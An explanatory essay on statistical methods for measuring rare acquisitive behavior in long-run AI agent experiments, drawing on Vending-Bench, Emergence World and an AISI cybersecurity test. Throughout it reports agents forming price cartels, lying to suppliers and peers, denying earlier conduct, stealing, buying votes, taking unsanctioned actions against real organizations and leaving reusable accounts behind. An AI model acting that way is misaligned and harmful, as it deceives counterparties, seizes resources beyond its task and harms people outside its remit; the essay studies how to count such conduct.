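# Run length, cost and statistical power in experiments on rare acquisitive behavior by AI agents

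## What these experiments look for and why they have so few runs

In long-run agent experiments, researchers let an AI system act in an artificial environment for simulated weeks or months and record what it does. Some experiments look for acquisitive behavior, in which the system gains or keeps resources, access or influence beyond what its assigned task needs, or gets them by means the rules forbid. The resources may be money, accounts, computing power or a hold over other parties. Researchers care about this behavior because, in many accounts of how an AI system might do serious harm, it would first need capital and access. The experiments are slow and expensive, so a typical study repeats each one only about five times, which is much of the reason the results are hard to interpret.

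These experiments test language-model agents. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe an agent as a program that lets the model take actions on its own to complete a task, in the simplest case through a loop of tool calls. A tool is a function the model may invoke, such as sending an email or checking a bank balance. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes the steps of the loop. At every turn, a controlling program sends the model the task text, the tool descriptions and the history of the run in one request. If the reply is a tool call, the program executes it, and the next turn begins with a longer history. The model receives no other information about its situation, so even the elapsed time is unavailable to it unless the program includes it in the text.

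A run is one complete execution of the agent, from the starting state to the end. A transcript is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Runs that share the same model, prompt, environment and tools belong to one condition. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so two runs of the same condition diverge, and an early choice stays in the history and affects what follows. The natural unit to count is therefore the run rather than the message, even when a transcript contains several thousand messages.

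### A simulated vending business

Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs released in February 2025, is a well-documented experiment of this kind. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve product slots. It searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them. Another language model writes the replies, using real information about each supplier. Goods arrive a few days later in a storage room, and a sub-agent, standing in for a human helper, stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. An economic model computes each day's sales from price, weekday, season and weather. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

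The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, came out in November 2025. It replaces the cap on messages with a limit of one simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, though bankruptcy still ends a run early. Suppliers may now overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and the prompt sets maximizing profits and that balance as the agent's primary goal. The headline score is again an average over five runs per model, according to the research organization Epoch AI. In a companion version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and may compete, trade or cooperate.

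Andon Labs built these experiments mainly to measure an ability. Backlund and Petersson wanted to know whether an agent could stay coherent over a long period and acquire capital, a capability they say has both valuable and dangerous uses. The company has since repeated this aim, saying in a statement reproduced in the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* that the public, researchers and policymakers should know how far AI systems can acquire resources on their own by running businesses. A high score is evidence of that ability, but only the transcripts can show whether the agent took more than the task called for, or took it improperly. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers agents in charge of physical vending machines, separates capabilities from misbehavior in its monitoring.

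### When acquiring something counts

An event is one occurrence of the acquisitive behavior, as the experimenter defines it before the runs. Earning money is not an event in a task that rewards profit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the Vending-Bench 2 table with an average balance of about $15,500, but it earned that money by doing its assigned task well. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

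Better candidates are hoarding cash or stock that the business has no use for, obtaining accounts or permissions that the job does not require, and taking control of a rival's supply. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's pricing. The business outlet Inc. Russia reports that, in a later series of tests, Claude Opus 5 similarly offered rivals wholesale discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it. It also planned to install a second vending machine, although its task covered only one.

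Other episodes look acquisitive but probably are not. In the most profitable run of the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept adding to its storage. Backlund and Petersson attribute this to mismanagement, because the agent ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of using the stock in its storeroom. In another run, the same model tried to get an employer identification number (a US tax number for businesses) and searched for permits for a new location. It had blamed the site for poor sales that were caused by its own failure to stock the machine. A reader who judged only by the agent's actions could record both episodes as events, while one who required evidence of purpose would probably record neither. With five runs in the study, that choice alone can move the apparent rate from 0% to 40%.

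### Why the runs are long

An agent has to accumulate resources before it can misuse them, and that may take a long run. *CEO-Bench* (2026) simulates running a company for 500 days. It also tested a 50-day version, in which no model finished above its starting cash balance. An agent in that position has no surplus to hoard and little it could use to make anyone dependent on it.

Some behavior also appears only late in a run. *Theory of Scene* (2026) extended GovSim, a game about shared resources, from its default of 12 rounds to 120. In the first round, agents using the paper's own method took barely more than they should have. But in the pollution scenario, half of their runs had exhausted the shared resource by round 28, well past the end of a default-length game. In Vending-Bench 2, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*,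 Claude Opus 4.6 steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later, so a one-month run could have included the steering but not the denial.

Some misconduct, however, appears early. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes agents making false claims to suppliers about competing prices on day 6 of one run, day 200 of another and, for a different model, day 303. These are selected examples, not first occurrences, so they are weak evidence about the hazard, which is the chance of a first event in the next unit of time, given none so far. If the hazard were constant, twelve separate months would be as likely to show an event as one continuous year. The argument for a long run therefore depends on the hazard changing as money, contacts and rivals' dependence build up, which the published transcripts do not yet establish.

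Run length can also be measured in several ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes loop iterations, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments that models process), elapsed time and changes made to the outside world. Its running example lasts for 98 agent actions and 22 minutes but contains only two outside changes, which determine the whole outcome. A simulated year may likewise contain thousands of messages but only a few opportunities, or points at which the event could have happened. Exposure is the total amount of activity observed, measured in days, messages or opportunities.

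Runs of the same condition can differ greatly in exposure. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet run in the original Vending-Bench lasted only about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed its orders had arrived before they had, declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. After that, it mostly refused to continue. The run had effectively ended before the event could be seen, which statisticians call censoring. Such a run is included in the total but provides very little evidence that the agent would not have hoarded or seized anything.

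### Two errors that small numbers produce

These experiments have few runs because each run is slow and expensive. A run of the original Vending-Bench took 5 to 10 hours, and a simulated year in the second version costs between $104 and $810 in fees for the three models that Andon Labs priced in September 2026. The leaderboard lists 63 models, so even five runs per model add up to 315 simulated years.

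The number of runs is also small because Andon Labs chose it for a different purpose. Each run ends with a balance in dollars, and the average of five balances is enough to separate a strong model from a weak one. A run gives much less information about a rare behavior, because it only shows whether the behavior occurred.

The quantity of interest is then the per-run rate, the probability that a run of a stated length contains at least one event. Suppose that the true rate is 10%. Each run has a 90% chance of containing no event, and if the runs are independent the chance that all five contain none is

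0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

If the true rate is 10%, five runs cannot give a correct estimate. In 59% of such studies, the experimenter sees no events and may report that the model does not behave this way. In the other 41%, at least one run contains an event, so the observed rate is at least 20%, twice the true rate.

The overstatement is worse for rarer behavior. At a true rate of 1%, about 95 in 100 five-run studies find nothing, and the other five or so report a rate of 20% or more. If all 63 models on the leaderboard had that 1% rate and five runs each, we would expect about three to show an event by chance. People would quote the transcripts from those three models, which would look worse than the other sixty despite having the same true rate.

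Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If detection means seeing at least one event, five runs have a power of 41% when the true rate is 10%. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For one event in five runs, a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, so the observed rate of 20% is a poor guide to the true rate by itself.

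Published results show both problems. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the company could not find any instances of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct that earlier models had shown, although the model still joined price cartels. If that finding rests on the customary five runs, a behavior that occurs in 10% of runs would more often than not go unseen. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, initiated every cartel in its series of arena games. Andon Labs called the result striking, warned that it came from "only 5 runs" and ran 24 more. Inc. Russia relays a similar caution about the July tests, saying that the benchmark provides individual observations more than a basis for confidently comparing models. This seems right, because a single transcript can prove that a behavior is possible under a given condition, which is enough for some decisions, but is very weak evidence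 of how often the behavior occurs.

### The order of decisions

An experimenter who does want a rate first has to define the event and the procedure for finding it in the transcripts, because a definition written after reading them can be made to fit whatever turned up. The experimenter then has to find out how much identical runs in the condition differ, which a small pilot can indicate, and what a run costs. It makes sense to divide the budget between longer runs and more runs only after these steps.

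The smallest rate worth detecting is a judgment about acceptable risk, not a statistical result. A 10% chance that an agent corners a rival's supply may be tolerable in a simulated shop but not in a system with access to real bank accounts. Once experimenters have chosen that rate and the study's power, they can calculate the number of runs. Comparing two models requires a separate calculation and usually many more runs. Experimenters who want to add runs in stages need to plan this before the first results arrive, because stopping at the first striking transcript systematically overstates how common the behavior is.

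Often the experimenter cannot afford enough runs, or long enough ones, to measure how often the behavior occurs. The experimenter can then look for a compressed-time design, which shows the agent a long period at a fraction of its full cost, or for estimation methods that do not require the behavior to occur unaided. If neither is available, the honest course is to drop the claim about frequency and present the study as a search for examples. The experimenter should also plan the form of the report in advance, including how it will treat runs that crashed, went bankrupt or collapsed early, because anyone who has seen the transcripts knows which treatment makes the result look better.

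## Deciding what counts as an event, and checking the count

A definition of an event is usable if two people working independently count the same number of events in the same transcript. "The agent gathers more than it needs" fails this test because readers will disagree about what an agent needs. A workable definition specifies the act, the record that proves it happened, the circumstances that make it excessive or forbidden, and when a repetition counts as a new event.

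For hoarding in a vending simulation, an experimenter might count an event whenever the agent orders more of a product although its storeroom already holds 60 days of sales and it has looked at the inventory within the past week. The 60-day threshold is arbitrary, but anyone can check whether an order meets it. Requiring a recent look at the inventory excludes most cases like the Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, where stock piled up through mismanagement. It makes sense to test the wording on a few pilot transcripts and leave those out of the results.

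### What a count of crimes leaves out

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days each, with ten agents per town and the same roles, rules and tools. They work at Emergence AI, the company that built the simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each controlled all ten agents in one town, and the fifth town mixed the four models. Each agent starts with three credits, can earn more by pitching its achievements to the others, and spends credits to restore its energy. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero. The agents have more than 120 tools, including tools for voting, research, punching, stealing credits and burning buildings.

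The rules in the experiment by Akkil and colleagues prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding resources. The researchers count a crime whenever an agent completes a punch, a theft or an arson. Each of these acts has its own tool, so a program can count them from the log without interpreting anything.

For a study of acquisitive behavior, however, this is mostly the wrong count. The paper's breakdown of crimes in the mixed world lists 158 acts of violence, 55 arsons and only 24 thefts. Even the punches are hard to classify, because according to the prompt, agents can restore their influence, one of the needs they have to maintain, by asserting dominance physically, but physical violence is criminal. A punch might therefore be an attempt to gain influence by forbidden means, and an experimenter could defend either counting it or leaving it out.

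The most clearly acquisitive conduct in the study was making false claims of need, which involved no criminal tool. Some agents told others that they had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent one, while the ledger (the record of every credit transfer) showed that they still had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues verified 18 such messages in the Claude world, 7 in the mixed world, 4 in the Grok world and 3 in the Gemini world. The Claude world, which had no crimes, looks worst on this measure, while the Gemini world, which had the most crimes, looks better than every world except that of GPT-5-mini, whose agents did very little.

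Hoarding does not appear in either count. The judge, a language model that flags events in transcripts, flagged no hoarding in any world. According to the paper, the judge cannot reliably detect hoarding from the short stretches of log it is given, so this zero is not evidence that the agents did not hoard. The ledger would support a better definition, such as holding more than ten credits for a full day while asking other agents for more.

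### Attempts, completed acts and repeats

Whether an act succeeds depends on the target and the environment as well as the agent. In the Grok world, agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. When Akkil and colleagues checked the records of votes and payments, they could confirm only two completed vote deals across all five worlds, and no completed bribes. Counting only completed acts would therefore give zero bribes and miss the five attempts made in the Grok world within about four days.

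Attempts are better evidence than completed acts of what an agent is inclined to do, because an agent that makes an offer shows the same inclination whether the other party accepts or refuses. Completed acts are more useful for estimating the damage the agent would cause. A study can record both, but it should name its main measure in advance.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced a similar choice in July 2026, after agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organizations. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful, so a count of successful attacks would presumably be zero. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that some agents left behind accounts that later agents could reuse, and creating an account is a completed acquisition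 even when the attack it was meant for fails.

The same figures show why events and runs need separate counts. The 19 improper actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, so 8% of runs contained at least one. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 0.16, which is the average number of actions per run, not the probability that a run contains one. The 8% also pools seven models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine runs, an average of about two in each, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17 runs, and Mythos 5 acted improperly in roughly half of its runs.

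Repeated events are weak evidence of how often the behavior starts. An agent that has stolen once has the theft in its memory, and its victim may retaliate, so one theft makes others more likely. In the mixed world of Emergence World, two agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown. The per-run rate and the hazard both depend only on the first event in each run, so the experimenter should record when that event happened and use the number of later events to measure severity.

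The definition also has to say when several acts count as one event. Akkil and colleagues note that one false claim sent to five agents produces five flags, and that the judge's 29 deception flags in the Claude world amount to about six episodes. They do not give episode counts for the other worlds, so it is unclear whether the Claude world would still have the most deception if episodes were counted instead of flags. A simple rule, such as counting the same claim on the same day as one event, would have made the worlds comparable.

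### Choosing the denominator

A count means little until we divide it by exposure. The company's own totals appear in a blog post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, which reports 683 crimes in the Gemini world and 183 in the Grok world. It is tempting to conclude that Gemini agents are almost four times as criminal. But the Gemini world lasted for the full 15 days, while all the Grok agents had died after about four. The daily rates are nearly identical:

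683 / 15 = 45.5 crimes a day for Gemini

183 / 4 = 45.8 crimes a day for Grok

If the Grok agents had survived and continued at the same pace, they would have committed about 686 crimes by day 15. The totals therefore differ mostly because the Grok agents died early and had less time to commit crimes.

Both durations are approximate. The paper's daily table of judge flags has entries on 17 calendar dates for the Gemini world and six for the Grok world. Dividing by those numbers gives 40 and 31 crimes a day, which are lower limits because the first and last dates are presumably partial days. The two rates may differ, but they are much closer than the totals.

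| World | Days observed | Crimes | Crimes per day | All judge flags | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 15 | 683 | 46 | 1,018 | 5 |
| Grok | about 4 | 183 | 46 | 414 | 4 |
| Mixed | 15 | 352 or 237 | 23 or 16 | 600 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | under 7 | 2 | about 0.3 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude | 15 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 18 |

The order changes again with other denominators. All ten Gemini agents survived, so that world had 150 agent-days and about 4.6 crimes per agent-day. The Grok world had at most 40 agent-days, and fewer if some agents died before the end, so its rate was at least as high and probably higher. Per action, however, Akkil and colleagues report a higher rate for Gemini (5.3%) than for Grok (4.6%).

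A weakness of the rate per action is that an agent can lower it by doing more harmless things, such as writing a diary entry after every theft. In the mixed world, Flora committed 114 crimes and Mira 102, but their rates per action were 7.8% and 3.1% because Mira took more than twice as many actions.

The per-run rate for a one-year run is the relevant figure for deciding whether to let an agent work unattended for a year. Rates per day or per agent-day are usually better for comparing runs of unequal length. To learn about the agent's inclination rather than its circumstances, we need the rate per opportunity. In Emergence World, an agent can steal only from someone at the same location, and it gains something only if the victim has credits. The log contains enough information to count these opportunities, but the paper does not report the count.

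Without such a count, inactivity can be mistaken for restraint. The GPT-5-mini world recorded only two crimes, but its agents neglected the actions they needed to survive, and all died within seven days. Only 23.5% of the town's buildings were visited by at least three agents, compared with 94.1% in the Gemini world, and agents that rarely go out have few chances to rob anyone. GPT-5-mini's crime rate per action was 0.4%, compared with zero for Claude and 0.4% for the Grok agents in the mixed world.

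Exposure also affects how we interpret crime counts over time. Crimes in the mixed world rose quickly and then leveled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest may reflect saturation or growing restraint within the population. According to the blog post, the plateau coincided with the deaths of seven of the ten agents. Three agents can commit fewer crimes than ten and have fewer potential victims, so crimes could level off without any growth in restraint. Plotting crimes per living agent would help separate these explanations.

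### Two totals for the same world

The blog post reports 352 crimes for the mixed world, but the paper's per-agent counts add up to 237. Both are supposed to cover 15 days of the same condition. The blog post's total is almost 50% higher, which needs an explanation because this is a simple count of tool calls, and the published material contains only partial explanations.

The definition of crime may have changed. The project description published with Emergence AI's code lists arson, theft and intimidation under the indicator for crime, whereas the paper lists punches, thefts and arson. Agents have a separate tool for intimidation, and 115 intimidations would account for the difference between the two totals. However, the smaller total already seems to include some intimidations. It includes one act of violence by Kade, an agent running on Claude, and the paper identifies that act as an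 intimidation.

The counts of arson do not agree either. The paper's breakdown gives Flora 28 arsons, but its narrative of the mixed world gives 56, twice as many. The larger number might include failed attempts, or one of the two might be a mistake. Using 56 would raise the total only to 265. The blog post and the paper might also describe different runs, since Emergence AI ran each configuration several times.

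Someone would have to count the events in the logs again to choose between these explanations. Until then, the number of crimes in the mixed world is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, even though the definition needs no human judgment. A study can avoid this problem by publishing a list of events with the run, the time, the agent, the act and whether it succeeded. Readers can then apply their own definition and see whether the conclusion changes.

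### Agents that share a world are not independent trials

What one agent does changes what the others in its world experience, so ten agents in one world are not ten independent trials. At the start of the Grok world, for example, Blackbox punched Anchor, who punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. By the end of the first day, five agents had committed violations. If Blackbox had not punched Anchor, several of these acts might not have happened.

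The independent unit is therefore the world, which in this case is also the run. Ten agents in the same world provide somewhat more information than one, but not ten times as much, and the design effect measures the difference. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the research organization METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 communicating agents joined one attack on the company Hugging Face. A study of such attacks would have to count this as one incident.

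Separate runs can also influence each other if they share an outside environment. In AISI's test, agents in later runs had access to accounts that earlier agents had left on the live internet. To keep runs independent, an experimenter has to reset everything an agent can change, including mailboxes, accounts and shared files.

By this standard, the published Emergence World results contain one observation per condition. Emergence AI says that it ran each configuration several times and that each world's overall behavior was consistent, although specific numbers varied. But it reports only one run per configuration, chosen as representative after the runs were seen, and does not give the number of runs or the range of results. Akkil and colleagues accept this limitation and make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

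In the blog post, Emergence AI states that Claude agents, peaceful by themselves, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed world, and suggests that a safe agent can drift by learning unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three violations in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. Kade committed all three.

Kade's own record provides a simple test, because it had the same role in both worlds. It took 1,826 actions in the Claude world without a violation and 4,122 in the mixed world with three. So 69% of its 5,948 actions were in the mixed world. Suppose that Kade was equally inclined to break the rules in both worlds and that the violations were independent of each other. The chance that all three would fall in the mixed world is then

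0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.33.

The three violations were also clearly not independent. They all happened in one episode on day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the shared library. Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from it twice. If we count this as one event, the chance that it would fall in the mixed world is 69%. Adding the other nine agents of the Claude world, who also committed no crimes, would make the contrast look sharper, but it would only add actions in a peaceful town, with no occasions for revenge.

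The bigger difficulty is that Kade never had the chance to retaliate for arson in the Claude world, because nobody committed any there. The mixed world may have changed Kade's norms, or it may have exposed an inclination Kade already had. Either would matter for safety, but only a change in norms would be drift. Since the platform can simulate a single rogue agent, Emergence AI could put a scripted arsonist into several otherwise all-Claude worlds and count the worlds in which any Claude agent steals. If Claude agents retaliate there too, they don't need to learn retaliation from other models.

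Akkil and colleagues also report an effect in the opposite direction, which they attribute to the influence of calmer neighbors. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but in only 0.4% in the mixed world. However, Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed world. Flora and Anchor, both involved in the fighting on the first day of the Grok world, ran on Gemini in the mixed world. A fair comparison would use the same three roles in both worlds, and preferably several worlds of each kind.

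### When the judge's errors outnumber the events

Many acquisitive events are not marked by a dedicated tool call, so researchers have to find them in the text. Having people read every message is usually too expensive, so most studies use an automated judge. But even a very accurate judge makes many errors in a long transcript.

Suppose that a run contains 4,000 messages and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces about four false flags per run. If the behavior really occurs 0.1 times per run on average, and the judge catches every case, the share of flags that are real is

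0.1 / (0.1 + 4) = 0.024,

or about 2%. About 98% of runs without any event would still contain at least one false flag, so the share of runs with a flag tells us almost nothing about the behavior. For half of the flags to be real, the judge would have to make no more than one false flag in 40,000 messages.

*Emergence World* used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to classify 70,489 actions from five worlds in batches of 50. Akkil and colleagues then checked every deception flag against the ledger, the records of votes and proposals, and the action log. In the mixed world, 12 of 28 flags were confirmed, 7 were false, and 9 concerned claims that no record could confirm or refute. In the Gemini world, 5 of 16 were confirmed, 3 were false, and 8 were unverifiable. In the Grok world, 4 of 8 were false.

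Many of the judge's errors were understandable. It flagged agents for fabricating accusations of theft or arson when the accusations were accurate, and it labeled offers to buy votes as deception even when the offers were honest. Such errors are particularly harmful when comparing worlds, because a world with more real crimes also has more agents talking about crime, which creates more opportunities for false flags.

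The judge's totals for all kinds of violation show a similar distortion. It produced 414 flags in the Grok world, where the blog post reports 183 crimes, and 23 in the GPT-5-mini world, where it reports two. The judge had flagged failed attempts, as well as diary entries and other messages that only mentioned a crime. The Grok world had 18 times as many flags as the GPT-5-mini world, but about 90 times as many completed crimes. Akkil and colleagues sensibly did not use the judge for crimes they could count directly from the tool log.

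Across all five worlds, the audit found 14 clearly false deception flags, or 0.02% of the actions, which is one-fifth the rate of the judge in the example above. A judge with a 0.02% error rate would still produce 0.8 false flags in a run of 4,000 messages. With 0.1 true events per run, only about 11% of its flags would be real. The Emergence World audit confirmed a larger share of flags because deception was fairly common there.

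False flags can be handled by checking every flagged passage. Thirty runs with four false flags each would give a reader about 120 passages to check, which is manageable. The experimenter should decide beforehand which records will settle a case, and ideally the reader should not know which model produced the passage. Akkil and colleagues also checked whether an outdated balance in the prompt could have misled an agent. They ruled this out in one case because the agent had repeated its claim over a long enough period.

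The experimenter also has to decide in advance how to count unverifiable flags. In the mixed world, 43% of flags were real if we treat all the unverifiable ones as false, and 75% if we treat them all as true. Reporting both figures is better than choosing one without saying so. The same goes for special cases. Eleven flags in the Claude world came from agents spreading false claims as part of experiments they had declared in advance. Akkil and colleagues disclosed that they excluded these as a matter of definition. Including them would raise the Claude count from 18 to 29.

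Checking flagged actions does not find the events that the judge missed. In Emergence World, when a request to the judge failed, the whole batch of 50 actions counted as clean. This happened four times each in the Claude and Grok worlds. The judge also saw only the first 300 characters of each action's details, and it may have been more lenient in the Gemini world because it came from the same family as the model there. The judge did flag every call to the three criminal tools, but these are easy to recognize, so this is weak evidence that it can detect a lie.

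To estimate the number of missed events, a person has to read a random sample of the items the judge did not flag, then multiply the share that contain events by the total number of unflagged items. If five runs contain about 20,000 unflagged messages and a reader finds one event in a random 1,000, the estimate is 20 missed events, with a 95% confidence interval from fewer than one to about 110. Finding no events would not be very reassuring either, because if 0.3% of the unflagged messages contained an event, 60 in all, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all 60 about 5% of the time.

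A narrow definition of opportunity makes the count much easier to check. Suppose a vending agent can corner a rival's supply only when it negotiates a wholesale contract, and it negotiates about 20 of these per run. A reader can then examine all 100 negotiations from five runs and doesn't need to estimate how many events the judge missed. When there are too many opportunities to read them all, the experimenter can sample those that seem suspicious at a higher rate, provided that the calculation accounts for the unequal sampling. The experimenter can also plant known events in copies of real transcripts and see how many the judge catches. Planted events tend to be more obvious than real ones, though, so this probably overestimates the share of real events the judge catches.

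If the judge's error rates are known, it is also possible to correct the total without checking each flag. Let q be the share of items that the judge flags, s the share of true events that it catches, and f the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. If p is the true share of items with an event, the judge will flag

q = s × p + f × (1 − p),

which we can rearrange to

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

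Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct the results of imperfect screening tests. Suppose the judge classifies whole runs and flags 30% of them, catching 80% of the runs with an event and wrongly flagging 20% of the runs without one. The corrected per-run rate is (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or about 17%. But if the judge actually flags 25% of the runs without an event, the corrected rate falls to 9%, and at 30% it falls to zero.

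The correction fails for rare events in single messages. In the earlier example, the judge flags 0.1025% of all messages; 0.1 percentage points of that are errors, and only 0.0025 points are correct flags. If the experimenter measures the error rate on 10,000 harmless messages and finds ten false flags, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which is roughly fifty times as wide as the share of correct flags. The formula may then return a negative number of events. The correction works reasonably well for frequent behavior, such as false statements to suppliers, but for an event that happens once in ten runs, somebody has to read the flagged passages.

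## Measuring how much identical runs differ

After counting the events in each run, we need to know how much the count would vary if we repeated the same condition. We learn much more about an agent from two events in each of five runs than from ten events in one run and none in the other four, although the average is the same. Published measurements of run-to-run variation deal almost entirely with task scores, so only some of the findings apply to acquisitive behavior.

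### Where the differences come from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program that serves it normally draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how often the program draws unlikely tokens. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely one.

The environment also adds randomness. In Vending-Bench, each day's sales include random noise. GPT-4o also makes up a price sensitivity, reference price and base sales figure for every product, which the program then stores. If an experimenter clears these values between runs, the same can of soda may sell well in one run and badly in the next, even in the same condition. The suppliers' model-written replies vary too, so the agent may deal with a generous wholesaler in one run and an unhelpful one in another. In a game with several agents, each rival adds more variation.

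Less obvious sources of variation lie in the systems the agent runs on and connects to. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list slow or unstable outside services, rate limits, and the rules for timeouts and retries. They stopped any query still running after 120 seconds and marked it wrong. In a simulated year, if an order timed out partway through, it could look to the agent as if the supplier had taken the money and never answered.

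Small differences between runs can compound. In most of the derailed runs that Backlund and Petersson describe, as in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18-day run, the trouble began when the agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date, before the goods had arrived. Checking the inventory again later in the day would have solved the problem, but the agents rarely recovered.

Noise in daily sales mostly averages out over a year, while the effects of a bankruptcy or a rival's lasting dependence can compound. Longer runs could therefore make outcomes more alike or less alike, depending on which kind of randomness dominates.

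### Why temperature 0 and a fixed seed do not remove them

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared pairs of runs at temperature 0. In one pair, Qwen3-32B had to fix the same problem in Django, a software package for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, the runs diverged, with one planning to search for a piece of code and the other planning to check the source. The first run looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

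Identical runs can differ because computers round the results of arithmetic, which makes a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with how many requests the server processes together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one is selected. Setting a seed makes the random draws repeatable but doesn't control the rounding, and at temperature 0 there are no random draws. Lowering the temperature delays the first difference between runs. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview, its median position moved from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in a run.

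Experimenters who use a hosted model control even less. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the agent versions and model names, but the provider's software build, load and routing could change at any time. The seed in their main experiments was only a label that no code read.

A seed for the environment is more useful, since the experimenter controls the environment. It can reproduce the same weather and demand noise in every run. But once two agents have acted differently, the same random number no longer has the same effect. For example, a hot day raises soda sales only for an agent that has stocked soda. Using a single seed throughout also limits the result to one simulated year, so it is better to vary the seed and record it.

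Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how the agent behaves. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same set-up. A rate of hoarding measured at temperature 0 may therefore not apply when people use the agent at its normal setting. Even if temperature 0 made every run identical, five identical transcripts would count as only one observation. We want to know how often the behavior occurs across the randomness the agent will meet in use, so the sample has to include that randomness.

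### How much repeated scores have varied

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on 500 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They combined each model with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations on all the tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce it.

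They then calculated how many passes an experimenter would need to detect a given improvement. If σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

passes. The factor 2.8 corresponds to a power of 80% and a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists. With σ = 1.5 points, a 2-point improvement takes 9 passes and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

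Bjarnason and colleagues count a complete pass through the benchmark's 500 tasks as one run, so nine of their runs are 4,500 attempts at a task. Averaging over 500 tasks reduces the noise by a factor of about 22 (the square root of 500) if the attempts vary independently, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points for a pass implies roughly 34 points for a single attempt. One simulated year of a vending business is a single attempt, so its result does not benefit from this averaging.

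The September 2026 study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka is closer to that situation because it repeats one task many times. A coding agent has to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score is the probability that the improved program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paired three agents with each of two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

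Scores varied more between identical runs than between pairings. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart on average. When the researchers compared two pairings on the same model by drawing three runs from each, the weaker pairing scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Using the same approximation as above, they estimate that detecting the largest observed differences between agents on the same model would take about 39 to 113 runs of each agent. This estimate covers two models from one family. Scoring noise can't explain much of the variation between identical runs, because retraining a delivered program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

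*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, October 2026) varied the set-up much more. Its agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models in four tasks, such as estimating the distance-related redshift of galaxies from images. The paper covers 432 configurations, which differ in the information given, the time allowed, the size of the model and other settings. Each configuration ran five times per task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

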